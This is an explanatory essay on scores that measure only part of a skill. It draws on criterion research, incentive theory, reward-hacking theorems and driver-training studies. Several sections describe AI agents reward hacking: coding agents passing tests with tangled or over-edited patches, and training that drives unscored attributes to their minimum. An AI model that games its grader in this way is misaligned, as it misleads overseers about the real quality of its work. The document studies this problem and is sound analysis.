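# Scores that leave out part of a skill: training and evaluating people and artificial agents

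## What does it mean for a score to leave out part of a skill?

People who train or evaluate a skill usually rely on a score, and most scores measure only part of the skill. Coding agents are one example. These AI systems take a written request, such as a bug report, and edit a software project's files to fulfill it. Developers mostly score them with automated tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and check its outputs. An agent gets credit if its change passes every test, but the tests don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

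The *target skill* is the whole ability the evaluator cares about, here writing software that works and that other people can keep working on. The *proxy score* is what the evaluator measures instead, here the share of tasks on which the tests pass. An *omission* is a part of the target skill that the proxy score does not measure, such as readability.

Such an omission can affect later work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) introduced CodeThread, a two-step experimental set-up. The first step takes human code and agent code that both pass the tests for the same task. In the second, an agent makes a further change to each version. In one example, the further change passes its own tests when built on the human code but fails them when built on the agent code, although both versions had the same score at the first step. The usual static measures of maintainability, which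 are computed without running the code, generally did not explain such differences. Because an agent made the further changes, the experiment gives only indirect evidence of whether a human colleague could read the code.

Tests leave out more than readability. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) looks for unnecessary edits in 6,724 patches (proposed changes to code) that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Maintainers who review agents' passing patches by hand find further reasons to reject them.

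### Omission, contamination and random error

Scores go wrong in other ways, and the remedies differ. Suppose the agent's training data contained the fix for a particular bug. The agent reproduces the fix, the tests pass, and the score rises for a reason that has little to do with programming skill. This is *contamination*, in which something outside the target skill raises or lowers the proxy score. If a test instead depends on a slow network connection, the same code might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, which is *random error*.

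A simple model can distinguish omission, contamination and random error. Let the target skill be T = R + O, where R is the part that the score records and O is the omitted part. Let the proxy score be S = R + C + E, where C is contamination and E is random error. Averaging the results of more tests of the same kind shrinks E towards zero. It does not change C as long as the new tests share the old flaw, and it cannot recover O, because S never included it.

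The model also explains why a very consistent score can be very incomplete. Psychologists measure consistency by *reliability*, which *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) defines as the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people rather than errors of measurement. If errors are unrelated to everything else, reliability in the symbols above is Var(R + C) / Var(S), which does not include O. A test suite that gives the same result every time can therefore have a reliability of 1 without measuring readability at all.

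Whether a score leaves out part of a skill depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. If a programmer needs to run a script once and then deletes it, readability is hardly part of the target skill, so a score that ignores it omits nothing important. An evaluator therefore has to define the skill before anyone can say what the score is missing, and people can reasonably disagree about the definition.

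### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone scored software agents. They use tests to choose applicants, then check the tests against a "criterion", a later measure of how well the chosen people do the job. In 1949 Thorndike described an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of a particular kind of selection or training. The "criterion problem" is that nobody can observe this goal directly, so every criterion in use is an approximation, and there is usually nothing better to check it against.

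The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) retells the standard example, which comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces needed pilots quickly and built a battery of psychological tests to choose them. To check the battery, they sent 1,311 men into pilot training without regard to aptitude. A little over 70 per cent failed. Every man with the lowest of nine possible scores failed, compared with only 23.9 per cent of those with the highest. That is a superb result by the standards of applied psychology, but it shows only that the battery predicted who would finish training.

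Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins wanted to measure how well pilots fought, so they asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. They compared these nominations with the nominated men's earlier test results. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted the nominations to any marked degree. The Army Air Forces reached the same conclusion using their own combat measures.

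The figures may understate how much the tests had to do with good combat flying. Pilots who reached combat had nearly all survived selection and training, so their test scores covered a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. Opinions of fellow pilots are also an imperfect measure of combat skill. Still, the Navy had no evidence of a stronger relationship, and the impressive training figures could not have provided any. Jenkins took up the problem in a 1946 article, "Validity for What?", where he complained that the literature of 1920 to 1940 held hundreds of articles on building tests and almost none on the criteria that the tests were meant to predict.

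Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, turned the complaint into a classification. Psychologists, they observed, had made the demand for validation almost a trade mark of the profession while giving little systematic attention to how anyone constructs a criterion. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a 2018 teaching note from the American society of industrial and organisational psychologists, lists the four faults that they distinguished:

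- *Criterion deficiency*: the criterion lacks elements that belong in it. This is omission.
- *Criterion contamination*: the criterion includes something extraneous. A supervisor who knows that an employee did brilliantly on a reasoning test may rate the employee's decisions more kindly for that reason.
- *Scale unit bias*: equal steps on the scale do not stand for equal differences in performance.
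- *Criterion distortion*: the evaluator combines the right elements with the wrong weights.

Distortion sits close to deficiency, since leaving an element out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

One measure can easily have several of these faults. The National Research Council gives the example of grades in military training, which were based largely on written tests. The grades gave verbal ability more weight than it had in the job, which is contamination, and they could leave out skill in handling equipment, which is deficiency.

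Educational testers arrived at much the same two ideas under longer names. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) described two major threats to the meaning of a score. With *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and misses important dimensions of the construct, which is the characteristic it is supposed to measure. With *construct-irrelevant variance*, the test is too broad and picks up differences that belong to something else. Some of these differences make a test harder than it should be for certain people, as when a history exam demands unusually good reading. Others make it easier, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a comprehension test, like the agent with the fix in its training data. Messick called this excess variance reliable, meaning that it recurs from one testing to the next and doesn't average out like random error.

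Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment and that people will argue over which is which. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates the score if the test is supposed to measure mathematical knowledge. But if the target is the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards described in 1989, a test that leaves out this skill is deficient.

### Why parts of a skill go unrecorded

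Scores often leave out part of a skill because measuring more of it would cost too much. Applied psychologists have long regarded the hands-on job sample, in which a worker carries out real tasks while an examiner watches, as the most convincing measure of performance. According to the National Research Council, they seldom found it practical because it costs so much to develop and run, so they used training grades and supervisors' ratings instead. Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, argued that multiple-choice tests, because they were cheaper, had virtually replaced school tests in which pupils write their own answers.

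Other parts of a skill appear too late for the score to catch them. The weaknesses that CodeThread exposed appeared only when somebody tried to build on the code. A less obvious example comes from human learning. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) point to research in which methods that improve performance during training lead to poor performance long afterwards, while methods that make practice slower and harder can work best in the long run. A trainer who scores people at the end of the course may therefore prefer the worse course. A score can also miss parts of a skill that are rarely needed. A half-hour driving test will seldom include a child running into the road, so the examiner usually cannot score how the driver would react.

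Some parts of a skill need judgement to assess. Here, *holistic judgement* means forming an overall opinion of the work without adding up separate criteria, as an experienced surgeon can when watching a trainee operate. Evaluators have reasons to distrust such opinions. Supervisors tend to let one good impression influence the rest of their assessment, rate leniently, give everyone similar ratings, and be inconsistent. The National Research Council recounts that decades of work on better rating forms brought disappointing gains in accuracy. Countable measures such as sales and production records are objective, but Gottfredson notes the standard criticisms that they cover only part of the job and are affected by working conditions the worker does not control.

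Sometimes a score leaves out part of a skill because nobody has noticed that the part exists. Gottfredson suggests asking a group of workers in the same job how to measure good performance, as a quick way to discover how little they agree. Because evaluators can't warn readers about a gap they don't know of, readers will tend to take the score as a measure of the whole skill.

### Describing, selecting and training

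If nearly every score leaves something out, an omission alone is not enough reason to reject a score. It is better to ask whether the score is good enough for a given purpose. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Cureton, who wrote in 1951 that the essential question is "how well a test does the job it is employed to do".

That is close to the modern meaning of *validity*, which is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly, calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect in its chapter on *Validity*. In its example, a school may have good evidence that mathematics test scores place pupils in the right course next year, but that evidence does not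 justify using the same scores to decide who moves up a grade or to evaluate the teachers.

Evaluators mostly use scores to describe a performer, select among performers, or train one. Leaving out the same part of a skill can be harmless in one of these uses and serious in another.

When evaluators use a score to describe performance, they can often deal with an omission by claiming less. If an agent's patches pass the tests on 70 per cent of a set of tasks, they can truthfully report that however unreadable the patches are, but the tests alone do not support the claim that the agent does 70 per cent of a programmer's work. Comparing an agent with a person also raises the question of *measurement invariance*, which is whether the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way for both.

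To select among candidates, an evaluator only has to rank them correctly, so the score doesn't have to cover the whole skill. If the people who are good at the recorded part are also good at the omitted part, the ranking will still be correct. This tends to be true of human workers. Viswesvaran and Ones report in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* that the different facets of job performance correlate positively, which suggests a general factor common to all of them. However, a positive correlation can be weak, and the case of the wartime pilots shows the risk of assuming a strong one.

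An omission can also mislead an organisation about which selection test to use. Brogden and Taylor held that a deficiency is most serious when the missing elements are related to the tests under evaluation. The National Research Council reports that, among Marine riflemen, scores on a general aptitude measure correlated at 0.51 with land navigation but at only 0.13 with live rifle fire (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The aptitude measure would therefore look less useful than it is if the criterion left out navigation. Leaving out live fire would probably make it look more useful, and a test of steady aim would lose most of its apparent value.

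Random error has a different effect from leaving out part of a skill. Gottfredson shows that, with a large enough sample, people using a noisy criterion will still choose the same selection tests as they would with a precise one. But if a manager uses the same measure to decide promotions, some people will get promoted by luck.

Training differs from the other two uses because the score changes the performer. Frederiksen worried, for example, that when schools are held accountable for their results, cheap tests that cover only some skills discourage teachers from teaching the rest.

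The link between score and behaviour is more direct for artificial agents. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries something and receives a number, the *reward*. Training then adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions or answers, to make whatever earned a high reward more likely next time. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, applies the scoring rule that produces the reward. For a coding agent, the grader can be the test suite. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, no program can check the answer, so the grader often uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria.

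Suppose the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A clear patch and a tangled one that both pass get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the clear one, however many attempts the agent makes. If tangled patches pass more often, training will push the agent towards them. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score in a way that lowers the target skill or fails to serve it. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how long training pushes behaviour towards a higher proxy score.

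For the same reason, evidence that a score works for description may not carry over to training. Passing a set of tests may be a fair sign of careful programming in general among agents that have never trained on them, but it can become a weaker sign once developers train an agent to pass. Gottfredson includes a similar problem, "susceptibility to compromise", among the properties of any performance measure, meaning that its validity or reliability may change with extensive use. To check for this change, the evaluator needs a *held-out measure*, a second measure of the target skill that played no part in the training or selection. For the coding agent, the evaluator could have a programmer who has never seen the test results try to change the code.

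## When does an omission do harm?

An incomplete score does the least damage when an evaluator only selects among people, without changing them. Suppose the scored and unscored parts of a skill have a joint normal distribution among job applicants, with correlation r. Applicants who score z standard deviations above the mean will then average r × z standard deviations above the mean on the unscored part. If r = 0.6 and z = 2, they average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 88 per cent of all applicants.

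An employer who hires these people does much better on the unscored part than by hiring at random, even though nobody measured it. The omission still makes selection less precise. Selecting equally strictly on the unscored part would have given an average of 2 instead of 1.2. Individuals also vary around the 1.2 with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.8, so about 7 in 100 of them will be worse than the average applicant at the unscored part.

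If the scored and unscored parts are uncorrelated (r = 0), high scorers are average on the unscored part, so selection neither helps nor hurts it. The wartime tests of pilots may have been close to this case. High scorers are worse than average on the unscored part only if r is negative, and even then they can be better at the skill as a whole. With r = −0.3, people hired for scoring 2 standard deviations above average (z = 2) would be about 0.6 below average on the unscored part.

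The formula assumes a normal distribution, and it becomes less reliable as selection gets stricter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for other distributions, and these depend on the discrepancy between the score and the true goal. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, selecting ever higher scores keeps raising the expected value of the goal. As extreme discrepancies become more common, stricter selection stops helping and eventually lowers that value, because the highest scorers are then mostly cases where the score is badly wrong.

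Computers can select much more extreme scores than employers usually can. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 applicants scores on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million computer-generated answers scores about 4.9. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines the effect of strong optimisation on language models trained with a reward that stands in for human preferences. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This penalty does not reliably prevent a poor outcome when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. When extreme errors are rarer, strong optimisation can still produce good results.

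### Moving effort and adding ability

Training can change the unscored part of a skill, and the trainer cannot predict the direction of the change from the correlation between the scored and unscored parts among applicants. Suppose a trainee divides ten units of effort between speed, s, which the trainer scores, and care, c, which the trainer does not. Let the value of the work be √(s × c), so that fast work without care is worthless. The trainee starts with 5 units on each, which gives a value of 5. If the trainee moves to 9 units on speed and 1 on care, the score rises by 80 per cent and the value falls to 3.

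Now suppose the training makes the trainee better at the whole job, so speed and care both reach 8. The score rises by 60 per cent and the value rises to 8. A trainer who looked only at speed would prefer the course that produced a 9 for speed and a 1 for care.

| Speed | Care | Change in score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | +20% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 3 | +40% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | +60% | 4.0 |
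| 9 | 1 | +80% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | +100% | 0.0 |
| 8 | 8 | +60% | 8.0 |

Two trainees in this table have a speed of 8, but one's work is worth twice as much as the other's. Real training probably both adds ability and shifts effort towards whatever the trainer scores. A trainee who ends at 12 and 4 has become lopsided, but their work is worth 6.9, still more than at the start.

Whether an omission does harm also depends on the starting point. A careful but slow trainee, with speed 2 and care 8, produces work worth 4, so a push towards 5 and 5 improves both the score and the value. The way speed and care combine matters too. If the value were s + c, moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 would not change it, because each extra unit of speed would make up for a lost unit of care. The omission does harm in the example because the supply of effort is fixed and the job needs some of both speed and care.

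### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied the same trade-off in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the American debate over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

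In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Each extra unit of effort costs the worker more than the last. The employer benefits from the work but sees only noisy signals of effort, and for some tasks no signal. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk and the employer is indifferent to it. The best contract maximises the benefit of the work minus the costs of the effort and of exposing the worker to bonuses that depend partly on luck.

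Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a linear pay rule, though it looks arbitrary, is the best possible rule when a worker adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results build up.

With a single task, only noise and the worker's dislike of risk hold the bonus down. A second, unmeasured task gives the employer another reason to keep it low. In simplified notation, the best bonus rate for teaching basic skills is

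a = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + N)

Here B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more effort on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. N grows with the noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. The important term is k, the amount of effort the teacher withdraws from higher-order thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills.

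Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so that N = 0, and that B₁ and B₂ both equal 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't interfere with each other, k is 0 and the best bonus rate is 1, the full value of the extra effort. If each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from thinking skills, the best rate falls to 0.5. If it takes away a whole unit, there should be no bonus. A more accurate test would not change this, because N is already 0.

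k can also be negative. If preparing basic lessons makes it easier to teach thinking skills, a bonus for basic skills increases the teaching of both, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than if only basic skills mattered. An omission therefore calls for weaker incentives only when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task harder.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example, a home-building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the contractor can shift effort freely between the measured and unmeasured parts, and that a job done with no attention to the unmeasured part is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing on time then makes the contractor put all effort into that, so the best contract pays a fixed amount, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

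That result also assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. Many people do work like this. Reinforcement learning has no close equivalent of a fixed wage. A developer can leave a capable agent as it is, but a constant reward won't teach it anything new, because it gives training no direction in which to change the policy.

Employers have options besides a weak bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the tasks are separable, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking. Instead of paying a bonus, an employer can also forbid competing activities, so that workers give up less by putting effort into the main job. The model does not supply a value for k,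 so field evidence is needed to determine how far real workers shift their effort in response to bonuses.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has a finite amount of computation to divide among the dimensions. In their model, a share λ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation's weights, and the remaining 1 − λ comes from what the developer wants. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unscored dimensions however it was trained, and they call reward hacking a structural equilibrium that developers cannot simply fix like a bug.

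"Too little" here means less than under the ideal division of the same budget, not necessarily less than before training. The loss can also be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each grows as the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5 with the scored dimension weighted correctly. The agent then puts 8 of its 10 units of effort into the scored dimension and 2 into the unscored one, yet the total value is only about 5 per cent below the best possible. If λ rises to 1, the unscored dimension gets nothing and the loss is about 29 per cent. The theorem establishes that some distortion exists, but a developer would still need to know how much the neglected dimension matters.

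Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools have 45 pairs, and twenty have 190. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of interacting pairs, the share of dimensions they evaluate shrinks towards zero. But that share isn't weighted by importance, and many of the unchecked interactions might hardly matter.

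### Rewards that cover only some attributes

An employer in the multitask model chooses the bonus with its side effects in mind. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) ask what happens when a person gives a machine an incomplete reward and lets it optimise for as long as it can.

In the model, the world has L attributes, and the person would like more of each. The reward covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A shared constraint limits the attributes taken together, so raising one uses up resources that another could have used. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world continuously and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest reward available. There are no other assumptions about how it searches.

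Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the machine stopped while some unrewarded attribute was above its minimum. It could still lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so it had not yet reached the highest reward.

Minimising the unrewarded attributes need not be a disaster, because the gains elsewhere might be worth more. The second theorem identifies when they are not. It has two conditions:

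- For any level of value, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than that level. (Mathematically, the affordable states worth at least that much form a *compact* set.)
- At least one unrewarded attribute can fall far enough.

Then optimising the reward eventually takes the person below any level of value, however low. When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. It holds if the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, each attribute contributes separately to both value and resource use, and the resources needed to raise an attribute further never shrink towards zero.

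Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best solution sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement only, the system ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which begins with high diversity and well-being, total value first rises, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happened with every pair of attributes they tried as the reward.

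In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because whatever the reward omits may reach its minimum before the loss outweighs the gain. In one of Neth's examples, the value of the world is happiness plus beauty, but the reward counts only happiness. Optimisation drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. Total value falls if the world started with 3 of each but rises slightly if it started with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and an incomplete reward can do harm in those cases too.

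Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some unrewarded attribute is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimisation carried to completion must then leave things worse than they are today. The speed and care example meets this condition because speed 5 with care 5 is worth 5, while any amount of speed with no care is worth nothing.

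Actual Balance is easier to apply than a condition about compact sets because an evaluator can phrase it as a question about the job. Would any amount of passing code that nobody can understand be better than the code the team has now? The answer may be yes for a script that somebody will run once and delete, but it is almost certainly no for a payment system that a bank has to maintain for twenty years. But Neth's result and the original theorems both concern the long run, and neither gives the point at which the decline begins.

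Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up avoid the harm. If the machine can hold every unrewarded attribute constant, and the reward values the remaining attributes correctly, each increase in the reward is an equal increase in value. This is almost true by definition, but it is hard to build a machine that leaves unchanged a long list of things nobody has described to it.

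Another remedy is for the person to watch and revise the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a machine could wreck an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before anyone reacted, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore relies on the machine being efficient, which means it lowers an unrewarded attribute only when it can use the resources for a rewarded one. If the reward then covers the J attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource, small increases in the reward also increase value. The person must update the reward before the machine has moved too far.

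In the speed and care example, once the trainee has reached 9 for speed and 1 for care, a unit of care is worth nine times as much as a unit of speed, so a trainer following this rule would have started scoring care long before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. If the reward always covers the attributes whose next unit is worth the most and the least, and the machine holds the others constant, the process converges on the best achievable state.

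These remedies require a lot of the person. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected that choosing the most valuable attributes requires knowing the true value function, and anyone who knew it could use it as the reward. The same reviewer pointed out that holding attributes constant is often undesirable. If a garden contains a growing tree and the reward leaves out its height, the machine would have to keep cutting the tree back.

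Another reviewer thought that the argument depended mostly on its assumptions, especially that more of every attribute is always better and that attributes contribute separately to value. This reviewer considered the model too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem, but raised the paper's rating after the authors agreed to simplify the exposition. A fourth reviewer objected that real systems have narrow tasks and that engineers test each objective before using it. That was true of most systems in 2020, but it fits today's general-purpose agents less well. The stronger criticism is that nobody could carry out the proved remedies exactly, because a trainer who could measure every attribute would not have omitted any.

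### Why leaving terms out is rarely safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for rewards that can never do harm. They call a proxy reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise its expected total while lowering the expected total of the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such switch exists.

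They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean or leave each of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen loses information but never reverses a ranking. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

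Ignoring differences in importance can cause the same trouble. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives them equal weight is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, leaving details out is safe as long as all of them together matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

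Even that protection disappears when the robot can act at random. In the earlier safe case, every room is worth 1 and the proxy ignores the kitchen. One policy cleans only the attic, with probability one half, and earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans only the kitchen, and earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is now hackable.

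Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the set of possible policies includes all the random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When policies can change by small amounts, an agent can do slightly more of some things and slightly less of others, in almost any proportion. Unless both rewards put the same relative weights on everything, some of these changes will raise one reward and lower the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best possible doesn't avoid the problem, because those policies can also be changed by small amounts.

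If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. Dropping the terms that are hard to measure may not produce such a proxy, as in the attic example.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies as a failure however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find them. It also treats a change that lowers the proxy reward and raises the true one the same as the reverse. A dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would give it a low proxy reward and a high true one, but there is no need to worry that training will produce that behavior. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

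A proxy is hackable if training *could* exploit it, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a correlated proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy.

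A similar limitation applies to the work of Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), who ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how closely an agent's values must match human values to rule out catastrophe when the agent has unlimited power to optimise. They show that a single mismatch can be enough to allow catastrophe in a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect. For example, an agent that controls two railway switches might agree with people about three of the four possible settings but put the highest value on the fourth, in which the trains crash. The result shows that an agent with very accurate values can still be dangerous, but it does not give the chance that training would produce this error. Cross and colleagues also find that a proxy can be catastrophic even when it depends on every attribute that people care about.

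### Competition, correlation and pressure

Whether an omission does harm depends first on whether the scored and unscored parts of the skill compete for something scarce, such as a trainee's practice time or attention during the task, or the computation a coding agent can use before it must submit an answer. They don't always compete. Clear code may be easier for the agent to correct, so training it to pass difficult tests could also make its code more readable. But if writing clearly only adds steps that don't raise the score, the same training will tend to remove the clarity. Which of these happens has to be tested, and the result can differ between a person and an agent doing the same task.

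The correlation between the parts also has to persist through training. It has a good chance of doing so if the parts share a cause that the training strengthens, as in the move from 5 and 5 to 8 and 8. The positive correlations among different aspects of job performance describe workers as employers find them, and don't establish what would happen to the other aspects if an employer trained people hard on one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target in one set of circumstances does not mean that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance.

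*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a numerical example to show how strong a correlation can look before it fails. In the example, a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt, and the reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
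| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's answers before training, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, far higher than the 0.6 in the hiring example. It is high because the third answer, which has the highest reward but the lowest quality, is rare. Training that maximised the reward completely would make the model give that answer every time, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.4. The fault in this reward is contamination, but an omission can have the same effect if a rare answer does very well on the scored part and very badly on the rest.

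The amount of harm then depends on optimisation pressure. In the speed and care example, moving one unit of effort from 5 and 5 lowers the value by 2 per cent, which a trainer might accept in return for some general improvement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents under the name "Goldilocks' Law". If people limit an agent's capabilities enough, some imperfect reward will lead to better results than today's, however little information they give the agent about what they want. Without such a limit, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information. One way to limit the pressure is to use a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

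A trainer can know that some amount of pressure is safe without knowing how much. The trainer can't learn this from the score either, because it rises by the same 20 percentage points with each unit of effort moved from care to speed, including the last unit, which destroys all the remaining value.

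## What happens to people trained to a partial score?

Trainers often drill the part of a job that is easiest to turn into an exercise. Follow-up studies in driving and surgery have had very different results. In several Nordic evaluations, drivers who had practised controlling a skid had no fewer accidents, and some groups had more. Trainee surgeons who practised on simulators usually operated better afterwards, although the simulators left out much of what a surgeon needs to know.

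### Skid training

Skid courses let learners practise regaining control of a car on a slippery track. They can see at once whether the car has come back into line, so success at the exercise works as a proxy score even if the instructor gives no mark. Safe winter driving also requires anticipating hazards, such as ice on the next bend, and having the restraint to slow down for them. A recovery exercise gives little practice in either, because the skid has already begun.

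In 1979, Norway divided driver training into two phases and introduced courses in driving on slippery roads and in the dark. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured the effect of each course on accident risk. In basic training (phase 1), neither course made a difference. In phase 2, the course on driving in the dark reduced accident risk for a couple of years, while the slippery-road course increased it. Both effects appeared only among men. Since the two phase 2 courses had opposite effects, extra training in itself is unlikely to explain the increase.

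*Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008), a later Norwegian report on driver training, describes Glad's suggested explanation. The course concentrated on making drivers more skilful, which may have made men overconfident in their ability and less wary of slippery roads, so that they took more risks.

A driver can become more skilful and less safe at the same time. Suppose the course makes a driver 10 per cent less likely to lose control on an icy bend at any given speed. If the driver then takes the bend at a speed that makes losing control 20 per cent more likely, the overall risk rises by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The driver goes faster because being better at recovery makes restraint seem less necessary. The cause isn't a shortage of effort, as it was for the trainee in the earlier example, who moved effort from care to speed.

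An economic model of driver behaviour explains the Norwegian findings slightly differently. Before the course, drivers there seem to overestimate the risk of skidding, and the course then lowers the risk they perceive by more than it lowers the real risk. If so, their excessive fear had been protecting them.

Christensen and Glad (1996) studied a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. Drivers who had taken the course had a significantly higher accident risk than drivers who had not. Christensen and Glad also compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry roads, which helps to allow for drivers who are worse everywhere, and used a regression to estimate the effect of the course alongside other factors. These two analyses also pointed to an increase, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Christensen and Glad concluded that the course may or may not have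 raised the risk, but clearly had not reduced it.

Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990, which allowed a much larger comparison. Researchers posted a questionnaire to 41,000 novice drivers, half of whom got their licences in 1989, before the change, and half in 1990. About three quarters replied. The researchers found no effect on accidents on slippery roads for men or women. In a smaller survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the new course were more confident of their skills and less afraid of slippery conditions.

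The Finnish drivers therefore gained confidence but had neither more nor fewer accidents. The researchers argued that high confidence need not make driving less safe, because safety depends on how and why drivers use their skills. In the example of the icy bend, a driver who keeps to the old speed gets the full 10 per cent reduction in risk. The Finnish result could mean that drivers became more skilled but cancelled the safety benefit by going faster, or that they gained hardly any skill.

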